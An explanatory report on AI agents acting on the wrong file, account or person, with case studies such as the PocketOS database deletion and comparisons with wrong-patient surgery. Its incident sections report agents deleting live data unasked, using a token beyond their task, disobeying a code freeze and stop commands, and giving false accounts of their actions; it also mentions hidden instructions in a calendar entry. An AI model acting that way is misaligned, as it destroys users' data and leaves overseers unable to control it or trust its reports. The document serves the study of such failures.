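# Wrong-target errors: when AI agents act on the wrong object, account or person

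## What a wrong-target error is

A wrong-target error occurs when an AI agent takes the right kind of action on the wrong object, account or person. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to "email Alex about the launch". The user's address book lists Alex Chen, who works on the launch team, and Alex Kumar, who works in customer success. The assistant writes a clear message, attaches the right document and sends it to Kumar instead of Chen. The email is correct except for its recipient, and it has already been delivered.

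In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) use this example and argue that many real harms from AI agents come from wrong targets rather than wrong actions. The claim is plausible and could be checked against incident records, but they give no count of incidents to support it.

### Agents, tool calls and lookups

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as email, a file system or a database. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives the user's request and whatever else is in its context, picks a tool and fills in the details of the call. The tool runs and its output goes back to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user something, or reports that it has finished.

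A tool call is the structured command an agent uses to act. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside systems, each tool has a name and a schema that specifies the arguments it accepts. An email tool might take a recipient's address, a subject line and a body. Some tools change things and others only read. A lookup is a read-only call, such as an address book search, that an agent uses to find candidates before it acts. Toolmakers can label a tool as read-only, but according to a 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the label is only a hint, because an untrustworthy server could apply it to a tool that deletes files.

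In the Alex case, the agent makes two calls. It first looks up "Alex" and gets two records, each with an address. It then copies one of those addresses into the email tool. The mail server uses only the address, not the name "Alex", and it would deliver to either Chen or Kumar because both addresses are valid.

An identifier is a string that a system uses to pick out one target. In an example from the Model Context Protocol specification, a server returns an ID for a shopping basket, and the model must include that ID in each later call. The specification advises servers to check on every call that the caller has permission to use the ID. This check would stop an agent from filling a stranger's basket, but if the user has two baskets, the agent could still fill the wrong one because the user has permission to use both.

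### Operation, target and the rest

Babu and Indukuri write an executed action as $a = \langle t, \hat{B}, x \rangle$, where $t$ is the tool or operation, $\hat{B}$ is the set of targets the agent has chosen, and $x$ is everything else. For the email, the operation is sending, the target is one of the two Alexes, and the rest is the subject line and text. An instruction can involve several targets. "Send Alex the latest launch document" involves a person and a file, and the action is wrong if the agent chooses either one incorrectly.

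She and colleagues instead put all wrong or unsupported arguments into one class, whether the argument is a sum of money or a payee. A practical reason to keep the target separate is that it can be harder to check. If a user says "pay Daniel $30", anyone can compare the sum in the instruction with the sum in the tool call. The instruction doesn't give Daniel's account number, so to check it, someone has to find out which Daniel the user meant and which account is his.

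Let $t^*$ be the operation that the user wanted and $e^*$ the intended target, the one the user had in mind. With a single target $\hat{e}$, a wrong-target error occurs when $t = t^*$ but $\hat{e} \neq e^*$. Suppose the instruction is "move the launch review to Friday", and the calendar also holds a launch sync:

| | Right target | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Right operation | The agent moves the launch review (correct) | The agent moves the launch sync (wrong-target error) |
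| Wrong operation | The agent cancels the launch review (wrong operation) | The agent cancels the launch sync (both wrong) |

A test that checks only whether the agent chose a suitable tool and filled in valid arguments would miss the wrong-target error in the top row. In a 60-task experiment by Babu and Indukuri, agents that had to act directly never chose the wrong tool, yet about a quarter of their runs counted as wrong-target errors.

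### Where the tie to the target breaks

Binding is the step that ties a description in an instruction to one target. It can fail because of a problem with the description or the identifier, or because something changes before the agent acts.

#### The description fits several candidates

"Alex" can fit two people, "the launch doc" two versions of a file, and "tomorrow's sync" two meetings. Babu and Indukuri define the candidate set as everything that is still plausible given the instruction and the surrounding data. A reference is ambiguous if the set contains more than one candidate.

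On this definition, ambiguity depends on the setting as well as the words. "Alex" is clear in a firm with one Alex but becomes ambiguous when a second joins. The user may not know about the new colleague. An agent can look up the name, find that there are two, and ask the user which one they meant.

If an agent guesses which Alex the user meant and emails the right one, it has not made a wrong-target error, however poor its procedure. Babu and Indukuri still count every such guess as unsafe when nothing in the instruction or the data could have shown which target the user meant. That is a sensible way to score an agent's caution, but it means their error rate can include actions that reached the right target.

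#### The identifier picks out something else

In a wrong-target error, the agent understands the user correctly but is mistaken about what a string refers to. Suppose a user asks an agent to empty a cache folder, and the agent deletes every file under `project/cache`. That path is a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another location, in this case a folder that three teams share. Similarly, if the settings for a test server and a live server contain the same storage volume ID, an agent that deletes "the test volume" also deletes the live data.

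MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists the general problem as *Use of Incorrectly-Resolved Name or Reference*. The entry covers names that lead a program to a resource outside the area it was supposed to touch. People make wrong-target errors too. According to course slides from the University of Alberta, the crew of American Airlines Flight 965 entered "R" for a waypoint named Rozo and got one named Romeo. The aircraft crashed into a mountain on its approach to Cali, Colombia. The slides list other errors by the crew, so the wrong waypoint was not the whole cause.

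A clarifying question does little good in these cases, because if the agent asks "Do you mean the project's cache?", the user will truthfully answer yes. A lookup helps if it resolves the identifier fully and shows what is actually there.

#### The target changes between the check and the act

An agent can also start with the correct identifier and still act on the wrong target because something changes before it acts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. MITRE's *CWE-367* gives the example of a program that checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link that has the same name but points to another file, so the program writes to a file it never checked.

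*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a web browser. Let $\mathsf{Bind}(a, s)$ be what action $a$ refers to when the page is in state $s$. The problem arises when the page changes from $s_c$ at the check to $s_u$ at the use, and $\mathsf{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathsf{Bind}(a, s_u)$. The paper gives an example from the Forbes homepage that involves no attacker. The agent looks at the page, and while the model is working out where to click, an advertisement loads over the spot it chooses. The click then opens the advertiser's page.

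Their definition is broader than wrong-target errors because it also includes values that change between the agent's check and its action. For example, an agent may check that an item's price is under budget, then buy the right item over budget because the price rose before it confirmed the purchase.

Agents are more exposed than ordinary programs because the model takes time to produce each step. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.7 seconds between the check and the act in a simulated Slack workspace. When they fused the two tool calls into one, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds. They also reviewed 66 tasks by hand in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each with at least two tool calls, and judged that the problem could occur in 56 of them. That count does not measure how often an inbox or a calendar actually changes at the wrong moment, which is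 presumably rare for many of these tasks.

Operating systems have good solutions to this problem. A program can hold on to the file itself rather than its name, or the system can combine the check and the use in a single step. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers have no standard way for an agent to freeze a page while the model decides. Their method instead watches the page during planning, inspects the record of changes just before the click, and aborts if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the exposed period from seconds to about a tenth of a second but doesn't eliminate it. Research on the problem in agents is young. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, found only these two papers on it.

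### Errors that look similar

Some other failures cause similar damage but need different remedies. One is performing the wrong operation on the right target. In an example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent calls a tool that sends Daniel the money. Checking Daniel's identity would not have helped, because the agent had found the right person.

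An agent may also act on the right target but do more than the user asked. Told to correct a date in the launch document, it opens the right document and rewrites half of it. Disobedience is a different failure, in which the agent correctly identifies the live database and changes it even though the user said to leave it alone. This can be hard to distinguish from mistaking the live database for the test one. The record of the agent's lookups is usually the place to check which happened.

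An attacker can also plant the wrong target. The Model Context Protocol post explains that language models cannot reliably separate a user's instructions from instructions that someone has hidden in a web page, an email or a calendar event. An agent that reads a doctored calendar entry may send private files to an address in it. The files then go to the wrong recipient, as the email did in the example of the two Alexes. That mix-up was accidental, but an attacker can study whatever check is in place and design the hidden instructions to pass it. Evidence that a check prevents accidental mix-ups is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attack.

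In one borderline case, a user asks an agent to delete last week's log file, and the agent also deletes forty other files in the same folder. It makes more sense to call this a wrong-target error than to say the agent did too much to the right target, because the user never meant those forty files and listing them before the deletion would have exposed the mistake. The rewritten launch document is different because the agent made too many changes, but only to the document the user had in mind.

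### Norman's description errors

People, too, perform the right action on the wrong object. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which someone did something they had not intended, about 200 of them from his own collection. He called one class of these description errors. In one example, a person put the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening. In another, someone threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. In a third, someone picked up a companion's piece of bread and noticed only after biting into it.

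According to Norman, people need to specify a skilled action only at the highest level. They form an intention, and learned routines complete the parts more or less automatically, each starting when the situation matches its conditions well enough. If the intention contains only a loose description, such as "the round opening that needs a lid", another object that fits it can trigger the routine. UXmatters (2020) summarizes this class of error as "the right action on the wrong object". Norman's category is somewhat broader because he defines it by the incomplete description, and his examples include slips of speech, such as saying "pencil" for "coin".

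"Email Alex" is a close parallel, but the person with the sugar bowl knew which vessel needed the lid. An agent receives only the user's description, not the full intention behind it, so it can make a description error through no lapse of its own.

Norman separates these slips from mode errors, in which a person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in a different one. For example, someone might type text into an editor that is in command mode. An agent that mistakes a live server for a test server makes something close to a mode error, and a fuller description of the file to delete would not prevent it.

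His remarks on detection also apply to agents. People catch a slip when they can compare what happened with what they expected. One of his subjects poured orange juice into a coffee cup, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee. An email tool returns the same success message whether the email goes to Chen or Kumar, so the agent has no mismatch to notice. It may first learn of the error from a puzzled reply from Kumar.

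### Why surgery is a useful comparison

Medicine already uses a version of the four-way table. The standard error types in SHERPA, a method for predicting human error, include "wrong object, right action", "wrong action, right object" and the case where both are wrong. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* applies SHERPA to an operation that opens an airway through the neck. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, five surgeons applied it to an operation on the hand, whose steps included the cut along the skin marking and the time-out checklist.

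Surgery on the wrong side or the wrong patient resembles an agent's wrong-target error in the ways that matter most for prevention. It is rare, so a team can go years without a case and conclude that its habits are safe. It is often irreversible. Usually someone in the room, often the patient, knows the right target, so the difficulty is getting that knowledge to the surgeon in time. Hospitals have also spent decades trying remedies, including the Universal Protocol, which requires verification, site marking and a time-out before the first cut.

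The comparison with surgery is weaker for marking the target. A surgeon draws directly on the knee to be operated on, so the mark stays with it. An agent relies on an identifier that is separate from the object, such as a folder path, and the same path can later lead to a different folder.

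## Incident reports: AI agents that acted on the wrong target

The best documented wrong-target errors by AI agents come from software developers, who often give an agent direct access to their files, servers and databases. Many of their reports include the command that did the damage, so a reader can often work out what the agent meant to act on, what it acted on instead, and where the error occurred. Most of these accounts rely on statements from the person who lost the data, and a few also rely on statements from the company that hosted it.

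### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane.

According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an API token, a string that authorises whoever presents it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also authorised every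 other operation, including deleting volumes. The agent's single request to Railway deleted the production database within nine seconds.

The request consisted of the token, an operation called `volumeDelete` and a volume ID beginning `3d2c42fb`. It contained no reference to staging, so Railway's server could not detect that the agent meant to delete a test volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume ID. Neither Crane nor Railway explains where the agent got the ID. It may have picked up the production volume's ID by mistake, in which case a lookup would have exposed the error. Or staging and production may have shared one volume. A lookup could then have correctly returned "staging", and the agent would have had to check what else used the volume.

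In the PocketOS incident, the agent chose the wrong operation as well as the wrong target, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. But most of the damage came from the wrong target. If the agent had deleted a volume that only staging used, PocketOS would presumably have lost some test data and a few hours of work.

Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so the request that deleted the volume also destroyed its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could recover was three months old. By Saturday, people were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

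Railway employee Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers can schedule their own backups, and Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not they do. The deletion cascaded to the backups in Railway's records, so they looked unavailable in the interface, but Railway recovered the database. In Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. About two days had already passed by then. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

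The two accounts are compatible if Crane was describing what a customer could see. PocketOS could not reverse the deletion without help from someone who had access to the off-site copies. An agent deciding whether an action is safe to try has only the customer's view, so it would have been right to treat the deletion as irreversible.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane wrote that every token carries full powers. Abdelwahab describes narrower kinds, including tokens that work only for one project and one environment, but concedes that Railway's design made the broadest kind the easiest to create. A token limited to staging would presumably not have worked on a production volume. Railway has since extended to API deletions the 48-hour delay that already applied to deletions made in its dashboard.

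### The mirror and its 614 links

A deletion in September 2026 comes closer to a pure wrong-target error, because it was a sensible step in work the user had requested. A developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

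The most detailed account of what followed is in Russian, by Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new one to delete the old mirror first. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that work much like symbolic links, which led to the developer's working files. The script should have removed only the links, but it followed them and deleted the files they led to.

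The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, and the developer put the running time at 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of the files belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counts the other 48,218 as live project files. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a version control program, keeps a project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer held the files' contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

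The agent had understood "the old mirror" correctly and had chosen the right folder. The error came from 614 paths inside the mirror that led outside it. Listing the files first might not have helped, because a program that follows links will show the live files as if they were inside the mirror. Asking the developer only whether to delete the old mirror would not have helped much either, since the developer did want it deleted. The agent needed to resolve each path to its real location and check that this was still inside the folder.

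This account comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* calls the deletion alleged. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of accidents involving agents and files, lists an earlier report in which Claude Code followed the same kind of link while removing working copies of a project. It permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

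### Mistaking the live system for a spare

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, lost the site's live system, including a database with years of course data, while using Claude Code to update a new website. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete.

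According to Grigorev's post-mortem, he managed the site through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases. Terraform keeps a "state file", a list of the resources under its control, and that file was still on his old laptop. Without it, Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. He also supplied the old state file. The agent loaded that file, which described the live site, and then had Terraform destroy everything listed in it.

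Terraform's destroy command can run without a named target, in which case it deletes everything listed in the state file. By swapping that file, the agent changed what its next command would delete. Before the swap, the same command would have removed only duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support, and Fortune quotes him as later saying that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make the changes and carry them out.

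People also make this mistake without an agent. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to fix the copying of data from the main database server to a standby. The engineer meant to empty the data folder on the standby but ran the command in a terminal on the main server, whose name differed by a single digit. According to GitLab's post-mortem, the engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes. Several of the company's backup methods did not work. GitLab restored a copy that was about six hours old and lost what users had added to the database since then. It planned, among other remedies, to make the command prompt on each server show more clearly which machine it was.

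The GitLab engineer knew which server was live but was mistaken about which one the terminal was connected to. This is close to what Norman calls a mode error. The agent in Grigorev's case made the same kind of error about a list of resources. The GitLab engineer could interrupt the command partway, but an agent that runs a fast script, as in the junction case, may learn the result only when the script has finished.

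### Paths that lead somewhere else

In several other cases the agent meant the right folder but wrote a path that the computer interpreted as a different folder. Unix shells, the programs that run typed commands, replace an unquoted `~` at the start of a path with the path of the user's home folder. In one report that Zhong and colleagues list, Claude Code created a folder literally named `~` inside a project and then tried to delete it. The shell substituted the home folder, which holds nearly all of a user's files, and the command deleted that instead. The path `./~` would have referred to the folder inside the project.

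The problem predates coding agents. In an exchange that includes Postavsky (2018), in *bug#30724*, a user of the text editor Emacs reported that its built-in shell replaced a tilde with the home folder even when the tilde was typed with the escape character that should have prevented this. The user had discovered the fault by wiping a home folder, and restored it from a snapshot a few minutes old. In 2020 the developers of R, a programming language for statistics, changed its delete function to never accept a bare `~`. Tomas, one of the developers, warned in *unlink() on "~" removes the home directory* that this blocked only one pattern and that the function would still accept other ways of writing the home folder.

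In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with a command that listed three project folders and then `~/`, the user's home directory. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis Claude later made from the log. Docker, a company that makes tools for running software in isolation, reports on its blog that the losses included the password store, so Claude Code could no longer log in. The command shows what the agent deleted, but not how `~/` came to be on the list.

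On Windows, wrong-target errors often start when one shell passes a command to another. Gizmochina (2026) describes a user who asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders. The script ran in PowerShell, which passed the deletion command to an older shell, and the quotation marks around the path were lost. This reduced the path to a single backslash, which Windows reads as the top of the current drive, so the script emptied the user's F: drive. A Cursor user reports a similar accident in *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*. The agent was trying to delete a leftover build folder, but the path was split between the same two shells, and most of the user's desktop was deleted.

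The effect of some commands also depends on the folder in which the agent runs them. `rm -rf *` deletes almost everything in the shell's current folder. In one report listed by Zhong and colleagues, the user interrupted Claude Code, the shell lost track of its current folder, and this command ran at the top of the project instead of in a build subfolder. In another, the agent mistakenly ran a deletion from the top folder and destroyed at least 76 saved changes that the user had not yet uploaded. The command would have been harmless one or two folders further down, so a reviewer who saw only the command could not have known it was wrong.

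An agent can also fail to recognise a folder under a second name. In August 2026 a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to make a backup. On Windows, the agent was using a Unix-style shell, which writes `C:\Users\` as `/c/Users/`. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent deleted the developer's real profile folder under `/c/Users/`, apparently to tidy up what it took for a backup it had just put in the wrong place. The path resolved as written, but the agent misidentified the folder. Checking the contents and their dates would probably have shown that the folder was much older than the backup.

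Later that month, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700-gigabyte home folder while Claude was testing a script's safeguards against deleting the wrong files. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which normally means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things. It is safer to test deletion checks on folders that nobody needs.

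### Replit and OpenClaw: a correct target and a disobeyed instruction

Two of the best-known agent accidents were not wrong-target errors, although the damage looks similar. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which it had not confused with another one.

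In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected the personal agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. Instead, it began deleting messages and kept going while she told it to stop, until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Yue said the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait when it did so.

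A check on the target would have passed in both cases, since the agent was working on Lemkin's database and Yue's inbox, as intended. Requiring approval for every deletion would have helped, provided that a program enforced the rule instead of relying on the model to follow it. The rule would have helped less in the junction case, where the developer might well have approved the deletion.

The PocketOS incident involved some of both. Cursor's instructions told the agent not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, but it goes against the spirit of the rule, and the agent treated it as a violation in its own explanation. The agent also appears to have been wrong about which data it was deleting, and that mistake would have been just as dangerous if Crane had asked it to clear out the staging volume.

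### A survey of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Users had filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

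They classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had harmed anyone. They worked through 100 reports by hand to label causes and consequences, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The table gives the causes that relate to wrong targets, disobedience and approvals. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

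| Cause | Reports, out of 290 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | The user asks the agent to archive files, and it deletes them |
| Wrong scope | 50 | The user asks the agent to delete only files it created, and it deletes all the project's code |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | The agent tries to delete a file named `~` and deletes the home folder |
| Ignored instruction | 38 | The agent discards three days of work with a command that the project's rules forbid |
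| Lost instruction | 28 | A long session overflows, and the user's instruction drops out of the model's context |
| Automatic approval | 80 | The user has switched on a mode that allows every action |
| Uninformative approval request | 31 | The request shows a routine setup command, which runs a script that could do anything |

There is no category for wrong-target errors, and the closest ones don't match them. "Incorrect tool use" includes the tilde case, a malformed path that wiped a drive, and presumably most quoting errors. "Wrong scope" includes an agent that deletes the whole project when the user meant only the agent's own files, which is a wrong-target error. It also includes an agent that searches the entire home folder for a file that should be in the project, which is too broad a search but changes nothing. Wrong-target errors may also fall under "wrong goal". Counting them would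 mean re-sorting the 290 reports by what the agent was aiming at in each.

Zhong and colleagues assessed consequences only for the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, excluding reports that lacked the relevant information. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. A successful deletion or a delivered email looks the same to the agent whichever target it reached. In 21% of these cases the agent recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing recovery steps.

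Among cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss), 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. In 42% of reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder into system files, personal files or stored secrets. These percentages include both accidents and leaks of passwords to attackers, which can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a good backup. They therefore do not describe wrong-target errors in particular.

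### Why approvals failed

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed some or all actions to run without an approval request. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of requests, which can reach hundreds in one session, and connect it with research on decision fatigue. One user in their list approved a series of configuration file deletions without reading any of the requests.

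In 31 reports, the approval request gave the user too little information. Coding agents usually show the command they want to run, but it can be hard to tell from a command what it will do. In one example from the paper, Codex had to replace a word in a single file. Its request showed a dense line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched it again. The user could choose never to be asked about that editing command again, but this would also approve edits to other files that the agent had not yet chosen. In another report, the request showed only the beginning of a chain of commands, so the user could not see what else would run.

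The cases above suggest that even a careful reader would struggle to spot the wrong target. A user must notice that the `~` is unquoted to refuse its deletion, and must know which folder the shell is in to refuse `rm -rf *`. Someone would have had to recognise `3d2c42fb` as the ID of the production volume to refuse PocketOS's deletion. In the 128-gigabyte case, the user approved a fix that the agent had proposed, but the approval didn't specify what the agent could delete, and it deleted the desktop while cleaning up after the fix.

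These findings are evidence against requests that show a raw command. They are much weaker evidence about requests that name the real target, such as "this will delete 48,218 files outside the mirror", because hardly any of the surveyed tools seem to have made one. Zhong and colleagues favour a different approach, a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed their effects.

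### Missing denominators

These reports don't provide an error rate. Zhong and colleagues say coding agents have reached millions of users, who may each run hundreds of commands in a session, but nobody has published how many of those commands delete something. Without that number, the risk per deletion could be very small or worrying, even with 158 incidents. The survey can't rank products for the same reason. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and Codex for 61, but the difference may simply reflect how many people use each tool and where they complain.

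Incident reports are also a biased sample. People write about a lost home folder or a company in chaos, and journalists pick stories with a striking number or an agent's apology. An agent that edits the wrong one of two similar settings files doesn't make the news, and its user may never find out. Zhong and colleagues report that, where this was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. That figure is probably too high for accidents in general, since users who notice nothing have nothing to report. Wrong-target errors probably go unnoticed and unreported more often than most other errors, because the action itself looks normal.

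All the cases here concern files, servers and databases. Zhong and colleagues deliberately covered only files, and no comparable survey covers agents that send messages, write in patients' charts or make payments. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare. A developer who loses a folder can post the command on GitHub, but a firm whose agent sent a contract to the wrong client, or a hospital whose agent put a note in the wrong chart, has good reasons to keep the details private, some of them legal. One report in the survey comes close to a wrong-recipient error. An agent miscalculated the encoded form of some Cyrillic web addresses and wrote the results into a live configuration, and one of them was a real domain that belonged to somebody else.

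People who file reports can also be wrong about the cause. One developer complained publicly that Claude Code kept erasing uncommitted work, but later traced the problem to another program the developer had built and left running on the same machine. Without that correction, the complaint would read like any other report of an agent resetting the wrong folder.

### Confessions as evidence

Several of these stories quote the agent's own explanation. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, and that agents may tell users what they want to hear. Crane was angry and had asked the agent why it did it, so it was likely to respond with a list of broken rules and self-reproach whatever had happened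 before the deletion.

The agent said it deleted a volume without looking up where else the ID was in use, and a complete log of its calls would settle whether that is true. It also said it "guessed" that the deletion would stay within staging, but a log of tool calls doesn't record the process that led to a call. That guess would make PocketOS a wrong-target error on the agent's part. The request can't confirm it, because the agent would have sent the same one if it had never distinguished between staging and production.

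Claude's diagnosis of the December 2025 deletion also combines a fact from the log with an inference. The log contains the command ending in `~/`, but it doesn't show whether the agent included that path "accidentally", as the diagnosis said.

Agents' explanations have also been wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore his database, but it worked when he tried it. The agent that deleted the profile folder during a backup replied "Sorry, typo", according to the developer, but `/c/Users/harih/` was a correctly typed path to a real folder.

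## How often surgeons operate on the wrong site or patient, and why

After an operation on the wrong site or patient, hospitals often question the surgeons and nurses, who can describe what they believed at the time, whereas a log of an AI agent's tool calls doesn't show why the agent made them. *The Wrong Patient* (Chassin and Becher, 2002) uses one hospital's investigation to reconstruct how a woman came to undergo a heart procedure meant for a patient with a similar name.

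### Joan Morris and Jane Morrison

Both names are pseudonyms. Morris, 67, had come to a teaching hospital with two brain aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. Doctors treated one and planned to operate on the other during a later stay. The hospital then moved her to the oncology floor instead of back to the telemetry unit, where staff monitor patients' hearts. She was due to go home the next day. Morrison, 77, was on the telemetry unit awaiting an electrophysiology study, in which doctors pass a catheter from the groin into the heart and stimulate the heart to investigate its rhythm.

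At 6:15 a.m. a nurse in the electrophysiology laboratory saw Morrison's name at the top of the day's list. She phoned the telemetry unit and asked for "patient Morrison", giving no other identifying detail. Someone the investigators never identified told her that the patient had moved to oncology, but Morrison was still on the telemetry unit. The laboratory's computer did not exchange data with the main hospital system, so the nurse could not use it to check Morrison's location. At 6:20 she phoned the oncology floor, where someone said that Morrison was there and that they would bring her down.

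Morris's own nurse was near the end of her shift. The chart had no order for the study, but the nurse assumed that someone had arranged it. Morris said she knew nothing about the procedure, did not want it and felt sick. The nurse told her she could refuse once she reached the laboratory.

When Morris objected again in the laboratory, the nurse paged the attending, the senior doctor in charge, who asked to speak to the patient. He had met Morrison briefly the evening before and was surprised that she now seemed reluctant, but he did not realise he was talking to someone else. He prescribed a drug for the nausea and told the nurse the patient had agreed to go ahead.

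The schedule showed that the patient had already given consent, but the chart contained no consent form. A fellow, a doctor training in the specialty, was surprised by how little relevant information the chart held. He discussed the procedure with Morris and had her sign a new form. Morris told another nurse, who was attaching the monitors, that she had "fainted", which seemed to justify a heart study.

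At 7:30 a junior doctor from the neurosurgery team found Morris's room empty, came to the laboratory and demanded to know why "my patient" was there, without using her name. The nurse replied that the laboratory had already postponed this patient's procedure twice, which was true of Morrison. The doctor left, assuming that his own senior had ordered the study. The procedure began at about 8:00. The attending stood at a console outside the room and could not see the patient's face because a drape covered her head.

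Between 8:30 and 8:45 a telemetry nurse called to ask why nobody had sent for Morrison, and a laboratory nurse told her to send Morrison down at 10. Around the same time the laboratory's charge nurse noticed that "Joan Morris" matched none of the five names on the morning list. She asked the fellow, who answered, "This is our patient." He was at a difficult point in the procedure, so she did not press him and assumed someone had added Morris to the list late.

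Shortly after 9:00 a radiologist who had also found the room empty phoned to ask why Morris was having a heart study. The attending said the patient on the table was Morrison, but the charge nurse corrected him. He looked at the chart, realised the mistake and stopped the procedure. Morris was stable and went home the next day.

By 6:20 the laboratory had the wrong patient, Morris. Everyone who joined later took her presence as a sign that a colleague had already identified her. Several of them asked questions, but most of their questions were no use for telling the two women apart. Either patient could plausibly have had a history of fainting, and "our patient" could mean anyone on the table. The name on the chart did distinguish them, and the attending discovered the error when he compared it with the name he had in mind.

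Morris knew that nobody had planned a heart study for her, and she said so repeatedly. It is less clear why she signed the consent form. Chassin and Becher suggest that she may have thought she was agreeing to the surgery on her second aneurysm, although they doubt she would have confused the two if the fellow had explained the study thoroughly. They also cite two surveys in which more than 60% of patients believed that consent forms exist to protect doctors' rights, and a signature given in that belief does little to confirm that the procedure is the right one.

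### Active errors and latent conditions

Chassin and Becher counted at least 17 errors and concluded that none could have caused the accident alone. Sending for a patient by surname was probably necessary for the accident to happen, but a single check of the name and record number at the laboratory door would have prevented it.

Chassin and Becher borrow two terms from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in complex organisations. An active error is a mistake by an individual, such as asking for "patient Morrison". A latent condition is a fixable weakness in the organisation that can go unnoticed for years, until it makes someone's error more likely or more harmful. This hospital had no standard procedure for verifying identity, its computer systems hardly communicated, and its teams exchanged information badly. Chassin and Becher treat pressures such as short hospital stays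 and staff cuts separately, because a single hospital can do little about them in the short run.

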